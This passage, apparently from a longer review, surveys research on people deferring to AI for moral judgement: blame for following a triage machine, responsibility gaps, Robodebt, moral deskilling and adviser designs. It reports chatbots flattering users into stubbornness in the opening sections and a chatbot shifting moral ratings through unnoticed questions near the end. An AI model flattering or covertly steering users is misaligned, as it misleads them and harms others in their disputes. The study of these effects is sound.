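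In the imagined conflicts, approval made participants surer that they were right, by 1.5 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.0 to 1.5 points. In the real conflicts, the effects were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person, which is closer to conduct than a rating is. Of the messages written after criticism, 75% contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after approval. But participants never sent the messages, and the researchers didn't follow anyone to see whether they actually apologised.

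The experiments compared approving replies with critical ones and included no neutral reply, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

It's also unclear whether the people discussing real conflicts behaved worse when they were less willing to apologise. Some had probably done nothing wrong, but according to the preprint, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat every user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It would have given bad advice to a woman who had ended a friendship with someone who kept insulting her, because she had no reason to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because independent readers had blamed the person in the story.

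People didn't have to see the machine as super-human, or even trust it much, to be influenced by it. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed AI as less trustworthy and its reply as lower in quality, but the reply influenced them just as much. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgements either.

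Whether the adviser seems impartial may matter more. Approval had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described flattering chatbots as "fair" or "honest". A reputation for super-human intelligence could make a chatbot seem more impartial. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity instead of varying it, and people may call an adviser objective because it agreed with them.

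Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and those who chatted about a real conflict were 13% more likely to say they would use the approving model again. A person could therefore come to rely on such a machine because it agrees with her, even if she doesn't think its judgement is better than hers.

### Can a machine make people behave better?

Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest a way to improve conduct. If criticism led some participants to apologise in their messages, a machine that tells people they were wrong could prompt apologies they would not otherwise make. The machine would have to be right about who was at fault, though, and users might prefer one that flattered them.

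Ordinary conversation with a chatbot may have little effect on generosity. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants made a decision that affected both their own money and other people's. Beforehand, some discussed it in a live chat with an AI, some with another participant, and some got no advice. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed their decisions on average. Some people could still have become more generous and others less.

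The paper also cites Babin and Chauhan (2026), who found that people in their economic games instead preferred human advice, and that it led to more generous behaviour than AI advice did. We can't tell from this comparison whether AI advice was better than none.

Some evidence about delegation is more encouraging. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* studied a game in which players decide how much of their own money to put towards a shared target. If the group falls short, everyone risks losing whatever they kept. As the paper's title indicates, people behaved more cooperatively when artificial agents acted for them.

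This doesn't contradict the die-roll results, because the incentives differ. A participant who lies about a die always gains, while a player who contributes too little to the group may lose everything, so some of the extra cooperation may have been prudence. Delegating may also help because a player who sets her contributions in advance can't cut them in anger when she sees others holding back.

Bonnefon and colleagues suggest delegating charitable giving in the same way. A donor could have an AI agent give away a fixed share of her income every month, which might make her donations larger and more frequent. The machine would carry out a decision she had already made, even when she might be tempted to go back on it. She would need to trust it to keep paying, but she wouldn't have to believe it was wiser than she was.

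## Who is responsible when a person follows a machine's moral verdict?

Suppose the ward manager gives the bed to the patient the machine chose, the other patient dies, and everyone later agrees that the choice was wrong. Experiments can help show how responsible she would feel and how much others would blame her, but not whether she deserves the blame.

### How responsible do people feel?

In psychology, the sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. It can weaken when a person follows someone else's orders. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as evidence that people who follow orders to harm others tend to feel less responsible.

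A machine can have a similar effect if it leaves people no choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each one, they had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

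Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, which was reasonable because they had almost no control over what happened. They also said they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

The result for two options is more worrying, because a second option might make someone feel responsible without giving her much control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices". For example, the ward screen could offer the manager a choice between the recommended patient and one who no longer needs intensive care. She might then feel she had made a decision that the machine had made for her.

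People can also follow a machine and still feel that the decision is entirely their own. In the Asch-style experiment on moral dilemmas, Venerina and colleagues interviewed participants who had heard an AI's reasons. The participants described the AI as a guide to the correct answer but didn't feel they had given up control. One said it was as if "there was no one beside me". Nobody had been harmed, though, so the interviews can't show how these people would have felt after a death.

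*The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people worked on a task beside a virtual agent that could act by itself. They said they felt less responsible for the outcome, but their brain activity tracked their own actions more closely. Closer tracking doesn't necessarily mean guilt, so this doesn't show that they secretly felt responsible.

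Some people may involve a machine in a moral decision because it makes them feel less responsible. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, used a game in which one player divides money with another who has no say. Players who involved an AI gave significantly less. Players who cared more about others were more likely to involve it, so a preference for the AI among selfish players doesn't explain the lower giving. Players who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it, though some may have decided that it was responsible only after giving less.

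People in organisations can spread guilt by saying that the team decided or that they followed orders. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, suggests that they can't share responsibility with an algorithm in the same way.

There is little direct evidence about guilt. In the 2022 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, 128 people imagined getting a restaurant bill with a mistake in their favour. They were less inclined to report the mistake if an AI system had produced the bill than if a waitress had, and lower guilt appeared to explain the difference. But they were deciding how to treat the machine, not looking back on harm they had done by following its advice. The ward manager's mistake hurts a patient whoever recommended it, so she may feel just as guilty after following a machine's advice as after following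 a colleague's.

### Whom do other people blame?

When several people and machines contribute to a harm, observers have to decide which of them caused it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) calls this the problem of cause selection and describes solving it as a critical first step in establishing liability.

Experiments seem to disagree about how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people blame an AI more if it seems to have a mind. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people hold even a simple AI warning system partly responsible for a car crash. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people assign more responsibility to an employee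 who works with an AI than to one who works with a colleague. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) found that people punish someone who follows selfish advice just as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a person.

| Study | What went wrong | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, third study | An AI showed a child violent videos | An AI described as having a mind, and a plain one | The AI's share of responsibility was 10.2% with a mind and 5.8% without; the company's was 23.2% and 29.5% |
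| Longin and colleagues | A driver crashed | An AI warning system switched on, and the same system switched off | With the system on, the driver's rating was 28 points lower and the AI's 47 points higher, on a 200-point scale |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A two-member bank team mishandled loans | An AI teammate, and a human one | The employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 with an AI teammate |
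| Leib and colleagues | Someone followed advice to keep money from a charity | An AI adviser, and a human one | Punishment was 4.33 and 4.35 points out of 20; the adviser's responsibility was 35.7 and 37.8 out of 100 |

Much of the conflict arises because these studies compare AI with different things. Suppose people would give the ward manager 90% of the blame if she had relied on a printed chart, 75% if she had relied on an AI, and 60% if she had relied on a colleague. A researcher who compared the AI with the chart would correctly conclude that relying on AI reduces a person's blame, while one who compared it with the colleague would correctly conclude that relying on AI increases it.

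The studies roughly fit this pattern. When Longin and colleagues replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device, switching it on did not make people hold the device more responsible. Participants had described both systems as tools, so the AI label seems to have made the difference. People held the AI teammate and the AI adviser somewhat less responsible than a person in the same role. One exception is an earlier finding that people blame a self-driving car that crashes on its own more than a human driver. Perhaps people blame an AI less than a human only when there is also a person to blame.

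Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame an AI teammate less because they see it as less free to act. In their second study, this belief accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the employee's share rose. If they are right, people might put more of the blame on a machine they see as super-human and independent. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't test such a machine. In the advice experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was similar to predictive text on a smartphone.

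The results also depend on how researchers ask about blame. Joo twice had participants divide 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and others, so any blame they added to the AI had to come from someone else. In another study, 163 people rated each party separately, and giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film increased the blame it received without reducing anyone else's. The shift in blame from company to AI in the table is also fragile because it came from 101 people and just reached statistical significance in one-tailed tests, which look for a change in only one direction. Neither the AI's increase nor the company's decrease would have been significant in the usual two-tailed tests.

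People in the driver study rated the driver and the machine separately, and the driver's rating still fell when the AI was on. But it also fell by 17 points with the ordinary device, so the study is weaker evidence that AI in particular excuses drivers than that people hold the AI responsible. When the driver avoided a crash, the AI's rating rose by 137 points, and people gave it about as much credit as the driver. A ward machine might similarly get more credit when patients live than blame when they die.

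The bank studies used a slider with the employee at one end and the teammate at the other, so participants couldn't blame the bank's managers or the software company. The employee's share also depended on whether participants imagined being the employee or judged somebody else. When 302 people imagined being the employee, they took 47.8% of the responsibility if their teammate was an AI and 40.8% if it was a colleague, so they still gave the AI slightly more than half. When people judged somebody else, they gave that employee about 65% with an AI and just over 50% with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't pre-register these studies, but the difference between AI and human teammates appeared in all four.

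The advice experiment is the only one of the four in which blaming someone cost money. Real participants had chosen whether to keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish them, with each point spent taking three from the person punished. They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish choices made without advice and 4.34 punishing those that followed selfish advice. Following selfish advice therefore reduced a person's loss by only about three points, and advice from an AI reduced it as much as advice from a person.

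The same participants held the AI adviser slightly less responsible than the human one, by two points on a 100-point scale. Leib and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, and the difference may be too small to affect what anyone does. They also asked participants to punish only the person who chose, so some participants may have ignored the adviser.

### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

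To deserve blame for a harm, a person must usually have had some control over it and known enough to foresee it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can undermine both conditions. Such a machine changes its behaviour after it is put into use, so neither its makers nor its users can predict or control what it will do. Blaming them would therefore be unfair, and blaming the machine would make no sense because it isn't a moral agent. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

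His argument works better for delegation than for advice. If the system assigns the bed without her approval, the manager may learn of the decision only afterwards. If she has to confirm the name on the screen, she controls the outcome, so the argument has to depend on what she doesn't know. She might not know, for example, that the machine ranks patients lower if nobody has recorded their symptoms recently.

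Some critics reply that people can deserve blame for using a machine they can't predict. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't tell which child it will bite, but he knows it might bite one. A hospital that installs an untested triage machine takes a similar risk. This reply doesn't cover a hospital that tested the machine carefully and still suffered a rare failure. In that case there may be nobody to blame, but that is also true of many accidents that involve no AI.

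Maximilian Kiener has argued that the problem is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The manager confirmed the name, the board bought the system, and the company trained it, so each may be responsible for the same death. The experiments that make people divide 100% of the responsibility hide this possibility. If two people push a car off a cliff together, we don't halve the blame for each. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Nils Köbis describes three layers of responsibility and begins with users, especially those who knowingly or subtly encourage unethical behaviour. That description fits people who tell a machine to maximise profit and ignore how it does so better than it fits a manager trying to help her patients.

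John Danaher replies, more surprisingly, that a responsibility gap can sometimes be a good thing. Some choices, such as those made in triage, are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the people who make them may feel guilty for years. Danaher argues that leaving such choices to machines could spare people that burden, though it would also have drawbacks. But the family of a patient who died may want someone to explain the decision and to apologise if it was wrong, and a hospital that had deliberately arranged for nobody to be responsible would have wronged them again.

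### Crumple zones and outsourcing

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and so protects the technology and the people behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, even though they had received misleading information in the control room.

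The manager could end up in this position if she has thirty seconds per decision, no explanation from the machine and a shift full of other work. The hospital could point out that she pressed "confirm". Elish worries that the wrong person will have to answer, which is almost the reverse of Matthias's worry that nobody will be fairly answerable.

In the bank studies, participants gave the employee extra responsibility without any information about who had made the mistake. This looks like evidence for crumple zones, but if an AI can't deserve blame, it is correct to give it less than they would give a human colleague. It is unfair to give the AI's share to the employee instead of the people who chose the system, but the slider gave participants no other option.

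Data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term "moral outsourcing" for a way of escaping blame in which people who build or use a system talk as if it had made the moral choices they made themselves. She points out that people readily call an algorithm racist, though nobody talks about a toaster that way. Similarly, *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may excuse harmful outcomes by saying that "the system decided".

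Joo describes a case close to the ward example. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center used an algorithm to decide who would get its first Covid vaccines. The list included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of whom were treating patients on the front line, but it also included some administrators and people working from home. The leadership apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". But MIT Technology Review reported that the algorithm was a fairly simple formula, written by people, that gave points for things like age and job. The people who chose those points had decided whose claims counted for more.

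The same mistake can be blamed on both the machine and the person who relied on it. A board might tell newspapers that the algorithm failed, then discipline a manager for not catching the error. Either way, the people who bought the system avoid most of the blame.

### What if she overrides a better judge?

Now suppose that the machine really is the better judge. The manager picks the right one of two patients 70% of the time, the machine does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Today they disagree. There are two ways this can happen:

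- the machine is right and she is wrong: 0.90 × 0.30 = 27% of all cases
- she is right and the machine is wrong: 0.10 × 0.70 = 7% of all cases

When she and the machine disagree, it is therefore right 27 times out of 34, or 79% of the time. She has a 21% chance of giving the bed to the wrong patient if she follows it and a 79% chance if she overrides it.

Two managers could both choose the wrong patient, one by following the machine and the other by overriding it. If people deserve blame for the risks they knowingly take with others' lives, the second manager deserves more, because she took a much larger risk. She would deserve the same criticism if she had picked the right patient by luck.

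That verdict holds only if she has no special reason to trust herself. Suppose she has just seen one patient collapse, the machine has no record of it, and this makes her 95% likely to be right. The machine is then right and she is wrong in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of such cases, and the reverse happens in 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so she is right in 68% of their disagreements. If she overrides the machine and is wrong, she has been unlucky rather than reckless. A manager who knew about the collapse and followed the machine anyway would be more to blame.

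She must also have good reason to believe that the machine is the better judge. A hospital can give her that reason for survival forecasts by showing her how often past ones came true, but this is harder to do for the ranking of patients. A manager who ignores a well-tested forecast on a hunch and gets it wrong therefore deserves more blame than one who trusted it. But if she accepts the forecast and overrides the ranking because she thinks the sickest patient has a special claim, she isn't clearly reckless, even if she is wrong about that claim.

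Her motives matter too. She might override the machine because she hates taking advice from a computer, or because she can't bear to turn away a frightened man. She might follow it because she knows her own limits, or because she wants to go home. Many philosophers think blame depends largely on whether a person cared enough about the people she affected. On their view, a manager who carelessly followed the machine could deserve more blame than a conscientious one who took a larger risk.

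People seem inclined to punish those who ignore advice. In the charity experiment, participants gave the harshest punishment to selfish people who had been advised to be generous, at 6.12 points compared with 5.41 for selfish people without advice. This is a limited guide to the ward, because the participants already regarded the choice as selfish and the advice reminded the chooser of something better. But participants also punished people who gave to charity after *selfish* advice slightly more than generous people without advice (about 2.2 points compared with 1.9).

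Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer studied a situation closer to the manager's in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's recommended drug dose, and whose patient was then harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, people judged a doctor who accepted its advice more leniently than one who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, people showed no similar leniency towards doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. A doctor worried about being sued would therefore have reason to follow the machine when it recommends the usual treatment, and less reason to reject its advice when it recommends something else.

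If the hospital disciplines only managers who wrongly override the machine, most will follow it even after seeing a patient collapse, and the one person who could correct its mistakes no longer will. Disciplining only those who follow it into a mistake will lead managers to ignore good advice. It would be fairer to ask managers in both cases what they knew at the time, whether they looked at the patients, and why they decided as they did.

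### What an inquiry decided

Courts have so far shown little sympathy for people who say they relied on a machine. Leib and colleagues mention American lawyers who faced fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for using AI-generated advice. A lawyer who files a document can check it first, so these cases are fairly easy to judge. Responsibility is harder to assign when a whole government department relies on a program.

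Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented examples. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare payments. The system often took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. A student who earned 13,000 Australian dollars in half the year, then claimed benefits in the other half while earning nothing, would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight and hidden that income while on benefits. The scheme removed much of the checking that staff had previously done and left people to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

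In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared with the government's agreement that the averaged figures could not establish her debt. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It criticised ministers and senior officials by name, and in a sealed chapter it referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the averaging method might not comply with the law, and staff who dealt with the cases had also objected.

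The commission found no responsibility gap. Robodebt did what people had designed it to do, and officials could have found out how it calculated debts. Finding out would be harder with a machine whose reasoning even its makers can't follow. Robodebt also made errors that a court could identify, but courts can't establish which triage rule is morally right.

But the commission mainly asked who chose the system, who received warnings and who could have stopped it. A hospital could answer those questions about its triage machine without deciding which patient should have had the bed. A board that bought the machine without testing it and ignored nurses' complaints would deserve more blame than a manager who had thirty seconds to press "confirm".

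## Does deference weaken moral skill, and can machines be designed to prevent that?

Whether the ward manager deserves blame for following a bad verdict depends partly on whether she could have seen that it was bad. After five years of pressing "confirm", she may no longer be able to tell. Philosophers call this moral deskilling, the loss through lack of practice of the ability to judge and act morally.

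### How the skill would be lost

Shannon Vallor, who developed the idea, thinks people acquire virtues much as they acquire practical skills. Her argument, which *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains in detail, makes a causal claim:

1. People become good at moral judgement by practising it and getting feedback.
2. Machines that judge for them take away occasions to practise.
3. Unless people find comparable practice elsewhere, their skill declines or never develops.

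Care robots are one of Vallor's examples. A nurse learns how to comfort frightened patients by spending time with them and seeing what helps. If a robot does the comforting, she stops learning. But Vallor doesn't oppose all care robots, because one that took over only the most exhausting tasks could leave the nurse more energy for the work she learns from.

On the ward, a machine that only forecasts survival leaves the manager's moral practice intact, while one that displays a name takes it away.

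The manager can't tell from outcomes whether she ranked two patients correctly, which weakens the claim about practice and feedback. Twenty years of practice may have made her faster and more confident without making her better. She does get some feedback, for example when a nurse objects, or when a family asks why and she finds she has no good answer. If a machine spares her those conversations, she loses that feedback as well as the practice.

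A calculation with invented numbers shows how deskilling could affect patients. Suppose the ward makes 1,000 of these decisions a year, and the machine is down for 20 of them. The machine is right 90% of the time. The manager is right 70% of the time on her own, notices half of the machine's mistakes, and never overrides it when it is right. The ward then makes 49 mistakes while the machine is running (half of the machine's 98) and 6 while it is down. Suppose that after years of deferring, she notices only one in ten of the machine's mistakes and is right only half the time on her own. The ward then makes about 88 mistakes while the machine is running and 10 while it is down.

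Those 98 mistakes are still far fewer than the 300 she would have made without the machine, so deskilling alone wouldn't make the machine a bad idea. But it would nearly double the ward's mistakes. Of the 43 extra ones, 39 come from errors she no longer notices and only four from breakdowns. All this assumes the machine ranks patients well. If it doesn't, losing the one person who could tell is much worse.

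### People who only receive good outcomes

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher raises the related worry that as machines do more, people will come to live mostly as moral patients, receiving good outcomes they did nothing to bring about. Philosophers distinguish moral patients, whose welfare matters but who don't set moral goals for themselves, from moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, and count adults as both.

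He compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. One of his examples is an official who denies someone welfare payments because an algorithm flagged possible fraud. If the official can't follow the algorithm's reasoning and isn't inclined to question it, he is little more than a "rubber stamp". He has technically made a decision, but without exercising any moral understanding.

Danaher's worry differs from Vallor's because it would remain even if nobody lost any skill. A manager with excellent judgement who never had occasion to use it would still be a recipient in Danaher's sense. His worry also doesn't depend on the machine being wrong, because people have less reason to take part in its decisions as those decisions improve.

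People who defer to machines could spend the attention they save on harder moral questions. Danaher accepts that losing agency in one area, such as driving, can increase it in others. But he argues that machines are moving into all the main areas at once. They are taking over paid work, making decisions in government and law, and, as personal assistants, starting to guide people's private lives. Vallor's *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) raises a similar doubt about whether automation will keep creating new and richer kinds of work, as it eventually did in the past.

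Both arguments are forecasts. Chan objects in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher needs to support his assumption that people will give in to the temptation to over-rely on AI in their personal lives. The records of Claude conversations give that assumption a little support, since very few show a user systematically handing over moral judgement.

The hospital largely decides what happens to the attention the machine saves on the ward. If the machine saves the manager an hour a shift and the hospital fills it with a second ward, she will exercise less moral judgement than before. If she keeps the hour, she might spend it with the families, or ask the board why the ward has only one free bed, which is a harder moral question than who should get the bed and one she would never have got from the machine.

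### What the evidence shows

No published study seems to have followed people's moral skill through months of AI use and then tested them, without the AI, on new cases. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covered 937 papers, 584 of which reported empirical work. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI, and they relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The reviewers found that writing on moral deskilling is mainly conceptual and narrative.

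Their searches ended in August 2025, so they will have missed newer work. They also looked only for harms and didn't assess the quality of individual studies. But their review also gives a reason not to assume deskilling is real just because it seems obvious. People once widely accepted that a smartphone reduces mental capacity just by lying nearby, yet in recent meta-analyses the effect is often indistinguishable from zero.

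Two of the chatbot experiments retested people after two weeks without the machine. However, Lyu and colleagues measured how strongly people leaned towards rules or consequences, and Teng and colleagues measured how immoral people thought certain acts were. Someone can become more utilitarian, or stricter about nepotism, without getting better or worse at moral judgement. Teng and colleagues also found that the changes didn't extend to how severely people wanted to punish the acts. Perhaps participants changed their ratings without much new thinking, though a person can also come to see an act as worse without wanting a harsher penalty.

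The nearest evidence comes from other skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the months afterwards. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Still, the drop is close to what one would expect from Vallor's argument, and it appeared within months, even though the doctors were experienced.

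Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested how AI assistance affects people who are still learning. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar coding library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had learned with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Participants who had asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The experiment is about failing to develop a skill, which is a greater danger than losing one for a new manager who has never ranked patients without a screen.

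Moral judgement may resemble these skills in some ways. A manager has to notice when a patient is too frightened to speak up, and that ability probably fades with disuse, much as the ability to spot a growth does. But people practise moral judgement all day, at home and with colleagues, whereas doctors practise examining bowels only at work. A manager who stopped ranking patients would still have to decide whether to cover for a friend who was late. It is not known how much of her general moral skill would carry over to triage, or how much skill she would lose.

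### Three advisers on the ward

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic" adviser and compared it with two other designs. An "exhaustive" adviser makes the moral decision itself and tells the user the result. An "auxiliary" adviser works out what the user's own values imply. A Socratic adviser has no set values to apply and helps the user reason, mostly through questions. The table shows how each might respond to the manager.

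| Adviser | What it tells the manager | What is left for her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | The eighty-year-old should have the bed. | Confirm or refuse |
| Auxiliary | You put the sickest first, so the eighty-year-old should have the bed. | Choose her values beforehand |
| Socratic | Last week you chose the patient with more years ahead. What is different today? | Weigh the claims and decide |

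The exhaustive adviser is the most likely to lead the person using it to approve its advice without thinking it through. It can also be the best choice if it is reliable and the person has only thirty seconds to decide.

Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen worked out an auxiliary adviser in some detail. According to *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016), the user gives each of her values a weight from 0 to 1. The machine scores each option on each value, from −1 if the option fully compromises the value to 1 if it fully upholds it. The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each one by the value's weight and add up the results.

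Suppose giving the bed to the eighty-year-old scores 0.8 for fairness to the sickest and −0.2 for overall benefit, while giving it to the forty-year-old scores −0.4 and 0.9. If the manager gives fairness a weight of 1 and benefit a weight of 0.5, the older patient gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the younger one gets −0.4 + 0.45 = 0.05. If she swaps the weights, the older patient gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the younger one gets −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, so the machine recommends the younger patient instead. She may have typed in those weights on her first day without much thought.

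The machine also adjusts the weights to match her behaviour. If she keeps giving way to the loudest families, it could learn to recommend that she do so.

Klincewicz's main objection is that an adviser tied to a person's values can't correct bad ones. He imagines John, an American whose upbringing has left him prejudiced against Chinese people. John sincerely gives justice the highest weight among his values. He sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese man, and the machine tells him that justice requires him to report the officer. John ignores it because he thinks Chinese people don't count in such cases.

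Klincewicz would prefer a machine that gives John moral arguments, for example from Kant or the utilitarians. People sometimes trust automated systems more than they should, so he hopes the machine could persuade those who would reject the same arguments from a person. But if an argument works only because of that excess trust, John is deferring to the machine, and he would have been just as ready to accept a bad argument from it.

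### Inspiring instead of commanding

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, defend the Socratic design by distinguishing two ways of learning from others. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window. Her belief depends on his reliability if he tells her, but not if he points, because she then sees the rain for herself. Landes and colleagues want moral advisers to help users see for themselves in the same way.

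Such an adviser wouldn't need to be a moral expert. In another of their examples, Rahij always jokes that Sonja got the statistics in her new paper wrong. One day the joke makes her think back, and she finds a real mistake. A machine with no moral insight could likewise ask the manager a question that makes her notice an inconsistency. She would judge for herself whatever she noticed, which avoids much of the difficulty of establishing that a machine judges well.

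She also keeps what she learns this way. Landes and colleagues point out that a person who has only followed an adviser is no better off morally once the adviser stops working. They also draw on Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement. Communities find their moral mistakes by having many people think about moral questions, so someone who always defers free-rides on everyone else's thinking.

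Phrasing advice as a question isn't enough to make the manager think for herself. "Are you sure you want to give the bed to the younger patient?" still conveys a verdict. A flat statement such as "the younger patient should have it because he has more years ahead" can make her think, provided she treats it as a claim to examine. According to Landes and colleagues, her attitude to the machine is what matters. She must take it seriously enough to answer it, but not so seriously that she takes its word.

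That balance would be hardest to strike with a super-human machine. If the manager believes it is wiser than she is, she will try to guess the expected answer to each question, as pupils do with a teacher who already knows it. A reputation for brilliance would therefore make a Socratic adviser less effective, though it would help an exhaustive one.

The argument also has a gap, because Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's *motives*, but questions mostly exercise reasoning. After a month of Socratic questioning, the manager might just be better at defending whatever she already wanted to do. They offer no experiment on whether she would care more about her patients.

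### Do questions protect people's judgement?

No experiment seems to have compared the three designs on moral judgement, but several studies bear on parts of the question.

Giving reasons for advice may do little to prevent deference. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave some people ChatGPT's advice on a trolley dilemma with an argument, and others the advice alone. Both groups followed it about equally readily, and the same was true when the advice was attributed to a moral adviser. The researchers suspect that people follow advice because it gives them an easy way out of a dilemma. The Asch-style experiment seemed to show the opposite, but its measure of conformity was hard to interpret. If Krügel and colleagues are right, adding an explanation to the ward screen would leave the manager about as deferential as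 before.

A machine that challenges people can also change their minds without improving their judgement. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading a language model's counterarguments. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which people gave others' advice only 20% to 30% of the weight in their own judgements. But these figures measure different things. If 30% of people adopt some advice entirely and 70% ignore it, the average weight they give it is 30%, which is within the earlier range. The study also didn't test counterarguments from a human, so it can't show that the machine was unusually persuasive.

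The Hong Kong experiment is the most troubling for the Socratic design, because its chatbot shifted people's ratings by asking questions much like those Lara and Deckers recommend. Participants didn't notice the intent, and they found this chatbot no less likable than the neutral one. Whoever chooses the questions can therefore influence the answers, and the manager might believe she had worked everything out for herself when the hospital's supplier had decided which considerations she would hear.

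The evidence from teaching is more encouraging. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system in which novice designers discuss ethical problems in groups that include several AI agents, each with its own role, values and opinions. The researchers presented the agents as peers, told students they were AI and let students challenge them. They report benefits, but they compared the system with earlier lectures, so the system's novelty or the discussion itself could explain the result. They didn't test whether the gains lasted, and they warn that fluent but unsupported answers may still carry too much authority.

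Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in mathematics. They gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either ordinary GPT-4, a tutoring version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI. During practice, students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better. On a later exam taken without AI, the ordinary GPT-4 group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as them.

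This is the best evidence that design can prevent the loss of a skill. But although students scored much better while practising with the tutor, they ended up no more skilled than students who practised the ordinary way. Teachers had also given the tutor correct solutions and common mistakes for each problem, and nobody can write such an answer key for choosing between triage rules.

### What developers tell their models

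Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning. Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic reasons that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them all towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

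Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If Claude comes to see further than people do in ethics, Anthropic hopes it will use argument and dialogue to help them see further too. On that approach, even a morally super-human machine should try to persuade people rather than expect them to defer.

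In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or steer them to serve the model's own agenda. In October 2025, it added a section on supporting people's ties to others, meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the model. Neither company requires its models to be Socratic. If the manager asked which patient should have the bed, both sets of rules would allow the model to answer and give reasons.

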